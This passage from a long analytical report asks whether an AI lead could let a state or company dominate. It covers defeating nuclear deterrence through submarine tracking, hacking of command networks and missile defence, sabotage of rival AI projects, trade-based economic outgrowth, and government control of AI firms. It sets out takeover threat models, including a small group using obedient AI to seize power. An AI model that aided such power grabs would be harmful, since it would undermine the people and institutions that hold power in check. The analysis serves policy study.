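That last simplification matters most for companies. If customers switch quickly to the best AI model, ρ is high, which always helps the leader in Sytsma's equations. In a real market, fast switching helps whichever company has just released the best model, and the lead changed hands nine times in little over two years. Investors who fund followers also weaken the link between income and hardware that μ represents. A government that directed its country's AI investment could strengthen that link, so the loops may be more dangerous between states than between companies.

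Sytsma says his results concern income, not power. He leaves open whether even a hundredfold advantage would let one bloc compel another, because that also depends on institutions, deterrence and what each side chooses to do.

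## Could an AI lead overcome military deterrence?

An AI lead of a few months would probably not let one major nuclear power safely disarm another. The leader would have to destroy or block almost every weapon its rival could fire back, and most ways of doing so need satellites, interceptors or drones that take years to build. Hacking and faster analysis of existing intelligence data need far less construction, so a short lead is most likely to matter in those two areas. But a rival that feared losing its deterrent might sabotage or attack the leader's AI projects first.

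### What a disarming strike requires

People who favour racing to superintelligence usually assume it would bring a decisive military advantage, meaning dominance over every state without it. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that this would require two things. Military capability would have to jump too quickly for rivals to keep up or interfere, and the new capability would have to defeat nuclear deterrents.

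Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, discussed the second condition with 80,000 Hours in November 2025. They described three ways to remove a rival's second-strike capability: destroy all its nuclear weapons at once, disable the networks that carry the order to retaliate, or shoot down whatever it launches. Wealth alone does not seem to be enough to overcome deterrence. By Winter-Levy's figures, the United States and South Korea together have 1,000 times North Korea's economic power, yet they can rarely make it do anything it strongly opposes.

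Suppose a rival has 400 warheads and a first strike destroys 95% of them. Twenty remain, each able to devastate a city. If missile defences then stop 90% of those, two still get through.

The strike could also leave many more warheads than the average. Suppose half the warheads are on four submarines, 50 on each, and the other 200 are on mobile launchers, one on each. If the attacker has an independent 95% chance of destroying each submarine and launcher, an average of 20 warheads would still survive. But there is a 19% chance that at least one submarine escapes with its 50 warheads, and only about one chance in 35,000 that no warheads survive. To have a 90% chance of destroying everything, the attacker would need a 99.95% chance of destroying each target.

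Real failures would be correlated. A sensor that can find one submarine may be able to find them all, which makes complete success more likely than this calculation implies. For the same reason, one good countermeasure could save the whole fleet.

Strategists disagree about whether a first strike would have any value if it didn't prevent all retaliation. According to Winter-Levy, most academics think that if even 10% of Russian or Chinese weapons got through, the damage would make victory meaningless. But American policy has long favoured "damage limitation", because losing two cities is seen as very different from losing 20. A government that took this view might make threats even if it couldn't prevent all retaliation, so how large an advantage is decisive depends partly on its leaders.

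### Submarines and mobile launchers

Submarines are the hardest targets to find. Seawater blocks radar, the oceans are huge and noisy, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with one another. AI could help by combining faint clues, such as sounds, magnetic disturbances and surface wakes, but it would still need sensors to collect them.

Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, suggests how a state might collect the data needed to track submarines. Radar satellites would look for wakes, laser satellites would search to a depth of about 200 metres in clear weather, and underwater drones would follow whatever the satellites found. The United States plans to launch the first satellite of a radar constellation in 2028. Pimpale thinks AI could make such projects affordable by the mid-2030s, so his case depends on a lead that lasts long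 enough to build them.

Submarine owners would have time to respond. They could jam sensors, play recordings of submarines through underwater loudspeakers, or keep their boats in defended waters near home, but they might do so too slowly. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was surprisingly good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow stretches of sea to reach the open Atlantic. Winter-Levy says its tracking was never good enough for a disarming strike.

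AI could help sooner against mobile launchers, the trucks that carry some of Russia's and China's missiles. The United States probably already collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can study. Software that analyzed them could narrow the area where a launcher might be, and a smaller area would take fewer warheads to bombard. Russia or China could respond by covering roads with netting, building decoys or driving the launchers faster, none of which requires advanced AI.

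Those defences help only if the owner knows it needs them. A rival could see a new satellite network from the ground, but not a better program for analysing pictures from existing satellites. Such a program could therefore give the leader an advantage within months, before its rival noticed. The leader would still need enough accurate weapons to hit everything it found at nearly the same moment.

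### Command networks

Winter-Levy considers hacking the most plausible way for AI to threaten a rival's command networks, though he is very unsure how well it would work. AI can search for software flaws much faster than people can, and exploiting them requires no new factories. The attacker would still need to get into secret, closely guarded networks and stay there unnoticed. If the rival discovered the intrusion, it might think an attack had begun.

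Nuclear states also avoid relying on one network. The American command system has more than 150 parts, including satellites, radars and mobile command posts. Some states' command bunkers lie about 700 metres underground, deep enough to survive a direct nuclear hit. Backup systems use different software and radio frequencies, and some may not be digital.

Disabling the command system might not prevent retaliation either. Each British missile submarine carries a letter in which the prime minister may have ordered a nuclear response if an attack destroys the country. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to trigger retaliation if the country's leaders appeared to be dead. A cyberattack is therefore more likely to delay retaliation while other attacks take place than to disarm a country by itself. Pimpale doubts that AI could take over early-warning systems outright, but thinks it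 could confuse or delay them.

### Missile defence

A defender of the United States would have less than 30 minutes to track perhaps hundreds of missiles, distinguish the warheads from the decoys, and hit warheads travelling at about 20 times the speed of sound. AI could predict the warheads' paths and perhaps design cheaper interceptors. But it would need reliable data about decoys to recognise them, and rivals could hide that data or stage misleading tests to falsify it.

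Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, is more optimistic in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He imagines robot factories producing thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile, and cites Iran's 2024 attack on Israel, in which defenders reportedly stopped 99% of about 300 weapons, many of them slow drones. If all 300 had been nuclear missiles, the same success rate would have let three through.

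Attacking has also been cheaper than defending. In Pimpale's example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million. He argues that AI could reverse this by cutting the interceptor's price to $100,000 while a rival without advanced AI still pays $1 million per missile. That would be a hundredfold cut, but he forecasts only a tenfold one, which would make the interceptor cost the same as the missile. Decoys and missed shots would still favour the attacker.

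Even a tenfold cut in costs looks ambitious on Pimpale's evidence. At two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly, research and administration account for roughly half to two thirds of spending. If AI did all of that work for free, total costs would fall only two- to threefold. For a tenfold cut, production costs would also have to fall by about 70% to 80%. Pimpale thinks they could fall a lot, because engineering and testing make up most of the price of many parts. A device that satellites use to find their orientation can cost over $100,000, though its components may cost only a few thousand.

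The total cost of missile defence is also high. Winter-Levy mentions a possible American system that would cost about $3.5 trillion over 20 years and might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's. Even at a tenth of that cost, there would be $350 billion of equipment to build and test. A rival could also avoid missile defences, for example with Poseidon, the nuclear-armed torpedo that Russia is developing.

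### Drone swarms and unknown weapons

Aschenbrenner also imagines millions or billions of mouse-sized drones that slip into a country and sabotage its nuclear forces. AI could design and coordinate them, but somebody would have to manufacture them, give them enough range and get them close to submarines and missile silos.

Ukraine has shown that a surprise strike on nuclear-capable forces can work on a small scale. In June 2025 it attacked Russian bombers at several airfields with 117 drones that it had smuggled into the country. But Ukraine says the operation took about 18 months to prepare, and parked bombers are much easier targets than submerged submarines or missiles in hardened silos.

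Weapons that don't exist yet are harder to judge. Aschenbrenner suggests that superintelligence might find a way to deactivate all of a rival's nuclear weapons remotely. Nobody can rule this out or estimate how long such a weapon would take to build. Future inventions could also help the defender by making weapons easier to hide or command networks easier to protect.

### Why nobody can rehearse

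An attacker can test only parts of the plan. It can fire interceptors at its own missiles, or follow a rival's submarine in peacetime and see how long it keeps contact. It can't practise sinking every submarine and destroying every launcher at once, and testing malware on a rival's real command network could start a war.

Simulations can replace some of these tests, but they include only what the attacker knows. Suppose a plan succeeds in all of 10,000 simulated wars, but the simulations leave out a 10% chance that the rival has a hidden reserve large enough for retaliation. The plan's real chance of success is then at most 90%, however many simulations the attacker runs.

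Lalwani asks whether an American president would believe an AI system that claimed to know the location of every Chinese nuclear weapon. Even a president who believed it would still have to order a nuclear attack based on that claim. Pimpale thinks that more accurate, less powerful warheads could reduce the death toll from millions to tens of thousands and so make the order easier to give. That might weaken the moral objection, but it wouldn't reduce the danger from any weapons the strike missed.

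The leader might never need to attack if its rival believed it could. Pimpale expects the threat alone to bring enormous bargaining power. But a demonstration convincing enough to frighten the rival could also show it which weaknesses to fix.

### How much of a lead would be enough?

Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of a couple of years would mean complete dominance if superintelligence sets off a broader industrial expansion. If AI improves itself very quickly, he thinks a lead of "mere months" could be decisive, because the first superintelligent systems might disable a rival's armed forces by hacking, before robot factories had built anything.

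His main historical example is the 1991 Gulf War, in which an American-led coalition with technology 20 to 30 years ahead defeated Iraq's army in a 100-hour ground war and lost only 292 people. But the coalition had spent years building its weapons, five months moving its forces into place and more than five weeks bombing Iraq before the ground war began. Iraq also had no nuclear weapons. The war therefore supports his claim about a lead of years much better than his claim about a lead of months.

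Winter-Levy and Lalwani think the main question is whether AI would create new military threats faster than rivals could adapt. They expect armed forces to need time for testing, training and new procedures even if the technology changes overnight. But they think governments should take a very fast takeoff seriously, because it could create dangerous periods when one side's weapons are vulnerable.

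| Argument | Takeoff speed | Lead required | Work during the conversion window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situational Awareness, short lead | Human-level to superhuman within months | Months | Hacking and a limited number of drones |
| Situational Awareness, longer lead | A century of military progress in under ten years | About two years | Mass production of drones, sensors and interceptors |
| Pimpale | AI automates most engineering by the mid-2030s | Long enough to finish several huge projects | Satellites, underwater drones and interceptors |
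| 80,000 Hours interview | Usually slow enough for rivals to adapt | Longer than rivals need to respond | Testing, training and coordination as well as production |

A follower does not always need equally good AI to protect itself. Unlike the second AI system in Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model, a nuclear state need not finish its own takeoff first. It can start building decoys as soon as it notices the threat, so the attacker succeeds only if

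attack preparation < time to notice + time to build countermeasures.

Suppose the attacker needs three years to build its satellites and weapons. If the rival notices after six months and needs another year to build decoys, the decoys are ready 18 months before the attacker is, however far behind the rival's AI is. But if the attacker needs only three months to improve its analysis of existing data, and the rival again takes six months to notice, the attacker is ready before the rival notices.

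A follower whose AI is only slightly behind has more options. It could use its AI to search for its own hidden launchers and move any it found. Given the lags of 2026, a Chinese developer would match the leader's current tools within about four to seven months. The leader's tools would have improved by then, but finding a submarine may depend more on sensor quality than on further improvements in analysis.

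### Sabotage before the lead matures

Threatened states could also build more warheads, put their forces on higher alert or let lower-ranking officers order a launch. These steps protect a deterrent but make accidents more likely. Kimball, in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, reports that the United States, China and Russia are already seeking to deploy more strategic weapons, though AI is only one possible reason.

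A state might instead try to stop the leader's AI project. Pimpale lists disrupting supply chains, corrupting training data, sabotaging training runs and directly attacking data centres, which would probably start a war. He warns that all of these work only before the leader has trained the systems it needs.

The decision depends on how likely the project is to succeed. Suppose a government thinks domination by a rival would be as bad as nuclear war. Attacking makes sense if

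e < q × s,

where e is the chance that the attack leads to nuclear war, q is the chance that the rival would otherwise gain dominance, and s is the chance that the attack prevents it. If q is 50% and s is 40%, the government would accept up to a 20% risk of nuclear war. If it thinks q is only 5%, it would accept no more than 2%. A leader that boasts about coming dominance is therefore giving its rivals a reason to attack.

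In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argued that this danger could keep the peace. They called the result "mutual assured AI malfunction" (MAIM), in which states hold back from aggressive bids for AI dominance because they expect rivals to sabotage any such attempt. Rivals could respond with anything from spying and covert interference with training to cyberattacks and, as a last resort, missile strikes on data centres.

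Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, question whether such a balance would be stable. States would have to be able to see and interrupt each other's progress, so security would have to be strong enough to keep models away from terrorists but weak enough to let foreign governments spy and sabotage. Barnett and Scher think today's huge training runs may make this possible, but that this could change. They also think threats of sabotage would carry a high risk of war.

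A foreign government would find it especially hard to know when to act. Even METR, with access to confidential data, could not say with confidence whether Anthropic had reached its threshold for faster AI progress. A foreign government would usually know less, and a software intelligence explosion might leave few outward signs because it needs no new chips. An attack might also fail to close the gap. If the United States has seven times China's computing power, destroying half of the American total would still leave the United States with three and a half times as much as China.

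MAIM also depends on threats that a government might not carry out. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over seemingly harmless research. They think that could change if a government had clear evidence of an intelligence explosion.

### The Manhattan Trap

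The usual case for racing to build superintelligence assumes that it would bring a decisive military advantage and that states understand this. Katzke and Futerman argue that these assumptions undermine the case for racing, because they give a rival a strong reason to attack before the leader finishes. Better security doesn't solve the problem, because a rival that can't keep pace by stealing the leader's work has more reason to use force.

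Katzke and Futerman see three ways the leader might avoid this conflict, all unattractive. The rival might not understand what is at stake, but then there would be little need to race against it. The leader might hide its progress, but this would be difficult with so many data centres and researchers. Or the rival might hold back because it expects to win, but the race would then be so close that nobody could slow down for safety without risking losing. They add that very rapid progress would make AI harder to control, and that whoever controlled it could threaten democracy at home.

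The first part of this argument leaves a gap, because a rival may not understand the stakes today but may in two years, and a government might race now to be ahead when that happens. The argument also applies only to people who expect a decisive advantage. Someone who wants better AI for its economic benefits or a modest military edge does not face the same trap.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, in which each state would rather hold back if the other does too. In their example, a state scores 10 if both hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if only the other races. If p is the chance that the other state holds back, then holding back is better when

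10p > 2p + (1 − p),

or when p is more than about 11%. With these numbers a state needs very little trust.

The score of 0 for being left behind makes cooperation look too easy. A state that rates domination by its rival at −50 should hold back only if it is at least 86% sure that the rival will too. Katzke and Futerman assume that states put survival first, so the lower score seems closer to their premises. Cooperation is still possible, but it would need reliable inspections, which they also recommend.

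Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib presented a shorter version of the dilemma in Lawfare in 2025. They argue that the winner of the AI race won't rule the world if AI leaves nuclear deterrence intact, and that if AI threatens deterrence, states will take dangerous risks to preserve it, whoever is winning.

### The triple risk

Rendall and colleagues argue that an American race to superintelligence carries three risks: another country could win, the competition could cause a war, or humanity could lose control of the AI. They also criticise Aschenbrenner's plan for the United States to win and then enforce safety rules on everyone else. The plan assumes that China would let the United States reach superintelligence without attacking, and that the United States could then intimidate or disarm China at an acceptable cost.

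Rendall and colleagues are less certain than Katzke and Futerman that a race would bring a preventive attack. Many policymakers still treat superintelligence as science fiction, which makes them less likely to start a war over it but also less likely to prepare for losing control of it. Rendall and colleagues see little public evidence that China is racing to superintelligence, though they warn that American talk of a race could persuade it to start.

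War could come even if AI never made a disarming strike possible. A state that feared such a strike might attack first in a crisis, perhaps over Taiwan and its chip factories. AI power is also harder to measure than missile or aircraft numbers, so two rival governments could each conclude that they would win.

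## Could one country or bloc outgrow the rest of the world?

A country that led in AI might come to produce nearly all of the world's output without attacking anyone. It would probably need more than half of world output before it could outgrow the rest of the world, and it would have to keep its technology from spreading. The United States produces about a quarter of world output and is eager to sell its AI abroad. Most economists also doubt that AI will make any economy grow fast enough for this to happen.

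### Growth that rises with size

In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), the forecaster Tom Davidson tentatively argues that one could. In recent history, countries have doubled their output roughly every 30 years. If two countries grow at the same steady rate, their relative sizes stay the same. An American economy eight times as large as Britain's would still be eight times as large in a century.

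Davidson expects this to change once AI and robots can do both mental and physical work. Today a country can spend its income on more machines, but it can't quickly add workers. With AGI, it could buy more AI systems and robots, whose output would pay for still more of them. Growth would then speed up as the economy got larger. He represents this with the equation

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t),

where Y₀ is the economy's starting size, t is time and k sets how strongly growth depends on size. On this curve an economy of size Y grows at the rate kY, so one that is twice as large grows twice as fast.

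Suppose two countries start at sizes 1 and 0.8, and neither trades nor shares technology with the other.

| kt | Larger country | Smaller country | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 1.25 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 2.9 | 3.5 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 3.8 | 26 |

The smaller country keeps growing and reaches each size a fixed time after the larger one. The ratio of the larger economy to the smaller still grows explosively, as it does when a follower stays four months behind in an accelerating takeoff. Unlike Sytsma's model for RAND, this one requires only a larger economy, not a lead in AI.

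Davidson also calculates how fast growth would have to be for one country to far outgrow another. If one country is 50% larger than another and both grow at 3% a year, the smaller is about 14 years behind. If it is still 14 years behind when output doubles every two years (growth of about 41% a year), it is seven doublings behind, and the larger country produces over 99% of their combined output. Davidson thinks that output could eventually double in weeks.

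### Starting with more than half

Countries that trade with each other grow together, so if the United States tried to outgrow the rest of the world, the other countries could form a single trading bloc. That bloc's economy would start three times as large as the American one. On Davidson's curve, by the time the bloc had grown tenfold, the American share of world output would have fallen from 25% to under 5%. He concludes that a leader needs over half of world output before it can stop trading with the others without falling behind. The United States couldn't easily reach half by bargaining, because the other countries would know that it would fall behind without them.

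Davidson thinks AI might push the leader past half of world output anyway, and compares it to the Industrial Revolution. Britain's share rose eightfold, from about 1% in 1500 to 8% in 1900. The United States' 25% share can't rise eightfold, so he multiplies the ratio of American output to everyone else's by eight instead. The ratio goes from 1:3 to 8:3, which gives the United States about 73% of world output. The same calculation takes China from 20% to two thirds.

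The dates chosen make the analogy look stronger than it is. The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated that Britain's share of world output was already about 2.9% in 1700, well before the Industrial Revolution, and about 9% in 1870. Over that period, British output grew about 3.3-fold relative to the rest of the world's. A similar rise would bring the United States' share to about 52%. Repeating only Britain's rise from about 5.2% in 1820 to 9% in 1870 would bring it to just 38%.

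Britain's economy was also much smaller than China's or India's in 1700, but Britain industrialised first. Its rise is evidence that an early lead in technology can raise a country's share of the world economy, and evidence against the idea that the largest economy pulls away. Britain did not keep its lead, however. It barred skilled workers from emigrating until 1824 and restricted machinery exports until 1843, yet the United States and Germany still industrialised, and the American economy overtook Britain's in the 1870s.

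A group of countries could pass the threshold more easily. Davidson counts the United States at about 25% of world output, the European Union at 15%, Japan at 4%, Britain at 3%, Canada at 2% and Australia at 1.5%. That comes to 50.5%, so the bloc would lose its majority if Australia alone left. With such a narrow majority, the bloc would also pull away slowly. After growing a hundredfold, it would be only about three times as large as the rest of the world.

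Even this majority depends on comparing economies at market exchange rates. After adjusting for lower prices in poorer countries, the same group produces less than 40% of world output. Market rates better measure what a bloc can buy abroad, but a bloc that had stopped trading would depend on what it could make at home.

### Doing without foreign suppliers

No country makes everything it needs. For example, only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits on chips. If the United States stopped trading, it would have to rediscover much of what ASML knows before it could make more advanced chips.

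Davidson replies that the loss might be bearable. If an end to trade cut every country's output to a third, a leader that had produced over half of the total would still produce over half. The loss might also be brief. An economy that doubled every year would recover in about 19 months, and one that doubled every week would recover in 11 days. At today's growth rate, recovery would take nearly 50 years, so a leader would want to wait until growth was already very fast. Davidson thinks it would more likely withdraw from trade gradually, or threaten to withdraw in order to get a deal that let it keep pulling ahead.

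This reply works only if both sides lose about the same share of their output. Suppose the leader produces 60% of world output. If its output falls to a third of its previous level while everyone else's falls by half, each side then produces half of the world's output. Suppliers could also bargain with the leader. In a later discussion, Davidson pointed out that ASML could wait a few months for the leader's rivals to catch up and sell to them instead, so it might be able to demand a large part of the profits.

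### Why AI would build up other countries

Davidson is least sure whether a leader could stop its technology from spreading. He expects it to spread widely by default, because most of the world's factories, workers and raw materials are outside the United States, and American companies with very capable AI would earn the most by using it there too. For example, their AI might direct workers in German factories to build better robots, which would then build the next generation there.

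When a company sells technology abroad, the buyer's country learns something about how to make it, and the company has little reason to care. The American government could ban such sales, but this would make the United States poorer in the short run, and American companies would lose revenue and might lose customers to Chinese developers. A country that wants the largest share of world output may therefore have to refuse to sell its technology, even though selling would increase its own output.

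Blocking those sales would therefore take a large, coordinated effort. Davidson thinks this would offend many Americans if it shut out other democracies. He sees two ways such an effort might happen. A small group might seize power in the United States and use obedient AI to control the country's trade. Or the United States and its allies might try to outgrow authoritarian countries by extending their existing export controls on AI chips. A bloc led by China could try the same.

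American companies might still collect much of the income from foreign factories. Suppose AI multiplies every country's output by the same factor, and American companies take a fraction c of the gains made abroad. As output grows, the American share of world income approaches

0.25 + 0.75c.

To end up with more than half, American companies would have to capture more than a third of the foreign gains. A single company that monopolised advanced AI might be able to charge that much. Davidson thinks that if several companies competed, the owners of factories and materials might keep most of the gains. Foreign governments could also tax the factories on their soil, or seize them.

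### Is copying too slow to matter?

Kokotajlo disagreed with Davidson in an online exchange about the essay. He argued, as he had in 2019, that technology would still spread at human speed, which would be too slow to matter if AI made the leader's economy move 100 times as fast. He thought even a small country could outgrow the rest of the world with a head start of years, or perhaps months, provided nobody attacked it or cut off its imports.

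Davidson answered that other countries would copy with the help of AI, either American systems or Chinese ones a few months behind. He conceded that in a very fast software intelligence explosion, AI that was six months behind might be too weak to keep up. But software can't improve rapidly forever. Once progress slowed, other countries would get roughly equal AI, and they could still catch up if the leader needed years to build its new factories and robots.

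The outcome therefore depends heavily on how fast factories and robots can multiply. Suppose the United States starts with a quarter of the world's productive equipment and has a six-month lead, during which nobody else's equipment grows.

| Time for American equipment to double | American share after six months |
|---|---|
| 12 months | 32% |
| 6 months | 40% |
| 3 months | 57% |
| 1 month | 96% |

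The United States passes half only if its equipment doubles in less than about four months. Davidson estimates a doubling time of around a year soon after AGI, which would be far too slow. He thinks it could be much shorter after a software intelligence explosion, because the leader would have far better AI to design the robots. Kokotajlo expects the industrial expansion to be well under way before software progress slows. Nobody has built a robot factory that can copy itself, so both estimates are largely guesses.

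### Splits inside the winning bloc

Some members of a bloc that outgrows everyone else could also go on to outgrow the other members. Davidson imagines 100 people with equal shares of the economy, 51 of whom form a trading bloc and outgrow the other 49. Then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25. People who foresaw this might refuse to join the first bloc.

Davidson gives several reasons why they might join anyway. Some would take the risk, as people who stage coups do. Members might use AI to make binding promises not to split again. He finds two other answers more convincing. A shared ideology such as democracy could hold a bloc together, and a single country has a government to stop half its economy from breaking away.

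The second of these does not help an alliance. In the 50.5% bloc that Davidson describes, the United States would produce just under half of the bloc's output. Once the bloc had outgrown the rest of the world, the United States would need only one partner, even Australia, to outgrow Europe and Japan as well. Allied governments would have to trust America's values and its future leaders, so they might prefer to keep trading with outsiders.

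### Unclaimed resources

Davidson's other route to dominance is to take resources that nobody owns yet. Most of them are in space, since less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches Earth. If a country could capture the rest and had enough raw materials, its output might grow by a factor of a billion.

A country could make a temporary lead permanent by claiming resources in space. Suppose the United States reaches 90% of world output because its technology is far ahead. Technology may eventually stop improving, and other countries' technology would then catch up. But if the United States had already claimed 90% of the solar system's energy, the other countries would still produce less because they would have less energy to use.

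It is less clear that a race into space would enlarge the lead. If countries claim resources in proportion to their economies, a country with 60% of world output gets 60% of them. An early start could give it a larger share, especially if space industries grow quickly. If two countries' space industries start at the same size but six months apart, and both double every month, the first will have 98% of their combined capacity. If they double every year, it will have only 59%.

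Other countries would have good reason to resist such claims, possibly by force, though Davidson leaves military action out of his analysis. He suggests that the leader might reassure them with a credible promise to respect their sovereignty, but the promise would have to hold long after they had lost the power to enforce it. Claiming most of the solar system would also be hard to reconcile with the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which bars countries from claiming territory in space. Davidson presents economic growth as a way to gain a decisive strategic advantage without breaking international norms, a description that fits trade much better than it fits claiming the solar system.

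### What economists expect

Davidson acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth very much. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed economists, AI experts and skilled forecasters, and the median forecast in each group was that the American economy would grow 2.5% a year. In a scenario where AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks by 2030, the median economist still expected growth of only 3.5% in 2050.

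*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey, reports that the 69 economists gave this scenario a 14% chance. Their 80% range for growth in 2050 under it ran from 1% to 7%. If the United States grew at 3.5% a year from 2026 to 2050 while the rest of the world grew at 2.5%, its share of world output would rise from 25% to about 30%. If it grew at 7% a year instead, its share would reach 48%, short of the half that Davidson's argument requires.

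The economists doubted an explosion partly because power plants, data centres and robot factories take years to build, and because no developed economy has sustained double-digit growth. The lack of a precedent is weak evidence, since no economy has been able to manufacture its own workers. The construction delays are a stronger objection. Robots might shorten them, but the whole economy can't double every few months if even a few essential steps stay slow. But a review by Erdil and Besiroglu, cited by Karger and colleagues, put the chance of explosive growth by 2100 at about 50% if AI can broadly replace human labour.

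The White House Council of Economic Advisers' *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) examines whether AI could repeat the nineteenth-century split between industrialising countries and everyone else. Most of the studies it collects estimate that AI will raise output by 1% to 45% in total, typically over ten years. If the United States alone got the full 45%, its share of world output would rise to about 33%. The paper deliberately leaves out AGI, though it cites Robin Hanson's 2001 estimate that an economy in which machines could do every job would grow by 45% a year, about the speed Davidson needs. The council's figures describe much less capable AI, so they don't refute him.

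The paper's evidence on who has AI and who uses it suggests that the poorest countries are in more danger of being left behind than America's main rivals. Only seven countries had a model in the top 200, but Israel, the furthest behind of the seven, trailed the United States by just 11 months. Middle-income countries accounted for half of the world's use of generative AI in 2024, and low-income countries for less than 1%.

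The council also describes an American policy of seeking dominance through technology exports. The European Union has agreed to buy $40 billion of American AI chips, and OpenAI and Nvidia are helping to build data centres in the United Arab Emirates. Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on AI supply chains, includes countries as different as Japan and Qatar. The council notes that Pax Silica's members have grown more than twice as fast as the G7 group of rich democracies since late 2022, but nearly all of that growth came before the partnership existed. Pax Silica could become the kind of bloc Davidson has in mind, but for now its members are buying the hardware they would need to keep up with the United States.

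## Would the advantage belong to a company, a state or a coalition?

A company would probably be the first to hold a large AI lead, because companies build the best models. Its home government could stop it from using that lead. In June 2026, for example, a US export order led Anthropic to switch off its most advanced models. The government would find it harder to use the lead itself, because it would need the company's staff or AI that could replace them. A coalition of allies might have weaker AI than the leading company, but some of its members make equipment that advanced chipmaking depends on.

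### What each of them controls

| | Controls | Needs from others |
|---|---|---|
| Company | Models, unpublished methods and the people who understand them | Legal permission, chips, electricity and physical protection |
| State | Law, armed forces and the land its data centres stand on | Technical expertise and usually the models themselves |
| Coalition | A larger market and more of the chip supply chain | Agreement among its members |

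The American government could not quickly build a rival to the country's AI companies. According to Segal, it invested about $3.3 billion in non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year, while private investment in American AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024. He adds that companies could cut weaker states off from models or computing power in a dispute over taxes or regulation. That threat would work best against a country with no other supplier. It would be much riskier for companies to threaten their home government, because it could use the police against them.

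The distinction between company and state matters less in China. Segal thinks the Communist Party is firmly in command there, even though its interests don't always match those of the technology companies.

### How a government can take control

On June 12, three days after releasing Claude Fable 5 to the public, Anthropic announced that the US government had barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) calls the order unprecedented. Because the order also applied inside the United States and would have covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, the company disabled both models for every customer.

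The government relaxed the controls at the end of the month. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that Anthropic promised to let federal authorities test its future models before release. A letter from the Commerce Department was therefore enough to stop sales and win concessions, but it did not give officials the models' weights or the knowledge to improve them.

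A government can also use procurement to put pressure on companies, but doing so can expose its own dependence on them. In March the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let it use Claude for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Segal notes that Claude was supporting American military operations in Iran at the time.

A government can also own part of a company. In July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the US government a 5% stake, worth about $42.6 billion. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company* says Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wanted every leading American developer to put the same share into a public fund, modelled on the one that pays Alaskans dividends from oil. A 5% stake would bring the government money but little control. The government has more control over U.S. Steel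 through a less valuable "golden share", which lets it veto some of the company's decisions.

Full nationalisation has supporters and opponents close to the government. Alex Karp, who runs the defence software company Palantir, said in September that it might be necessary (Mint, *Palantir’s Karp joins Altman, Amodei, Musk in calling for AI guardrails*). He also accused Anthropic and OpenAI of inviting state involvement to escape lawsuits and steady their finances (Il Foglio, *Governments are no longer Big Tech’s worst nightmare*, 2026). That same month the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, opposed even partial state ownership, saying he did not want government "to get in the middle" (BOL News, *Pentagon’s Emil Michael urges Trump administration to reject government stakes*).

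American presidents have seized industries. Woodrow Wilson took over the railways in 1917 under a law that Congress had passed. Harry Truman seized the steel mills in April 1952 without such a law, and the Supreme Court ruled about eight weeks later that he had no authority to do it. Eight weeks could be a long time in a fast takeoff. If the government seized an AI company whose models doubled in capability every month, the models would be almost four times as capable by the time a court ordered the government to return them.

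A government would also gain less from seizing an AI company if the company's researchers resigned. Their resignations would matter less as AI took over the research, so nationalisation might become most attractive when it would give officials the most power.

### Could a company outgrow the world?

Tom Davidson's Forethought essay on whether a country could outgrow everyone else also considers whether a single company could. In his scenario, the company would first automate AI research and gain a monopoly on the best AI. It might protect that monopoly by buying most of the world's AI chips, lobbying for favourable rules, making the government depend on its services or sabotaging its rivals. It would then control nearly all of the world's mental labour, adjusted for quality.

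It would still need factories, robots and other physical capital. Davidson estimates that the rest of the world has about $400 trillion of productive capital, far too much for any company to buy. The company would have to make equipment that could make more of itself, and do it before a competitor caught up. He supposes, generously, that it acquires $1 trillion of capital and then has nine months left. If that capital doubles every month, it reaches

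$1 trillion × 2⁹ = $512 trillion.

The result depends mainly on the monthly doubling.

| Doubling time | Capital after nine months | Time to reach $400 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | $512 trillion | 8.6 months |
| 2 months | $23 trillion | 17 months |
| 3 months | $8 trillion | 26 months |
| 12 months | $1.7 trillion | 8.6 years |

Starting with $10 trillion would not help much, because the company would still have to double its capital about every 1.7 months. The calculation also assumes that nobody else's capital grows.

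Davidson at first found the scenario plausible but unlikely, because he expected capital to double only about once a year soon after AGI. He now finds it more plausible, because he decided that the analysis should assume the stronger AI the company would have just after a software intelligence explosion.

The initial trillion dollars may be within a company's reach. Anthropic's purchase and lease commitments already come close to that, though most are for computing power rather than for building factories. A nine-month monopoly seems less likely, because the two leading developers are less than a month apart. The government would also have strong reasons to step in, because a company with that many factories could make weapons. But a company would have one advantage over a country, since it could refuse any sale that helped others copy its technology, while a country's companies would compete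 to make such sales.

### Taking power inside a state

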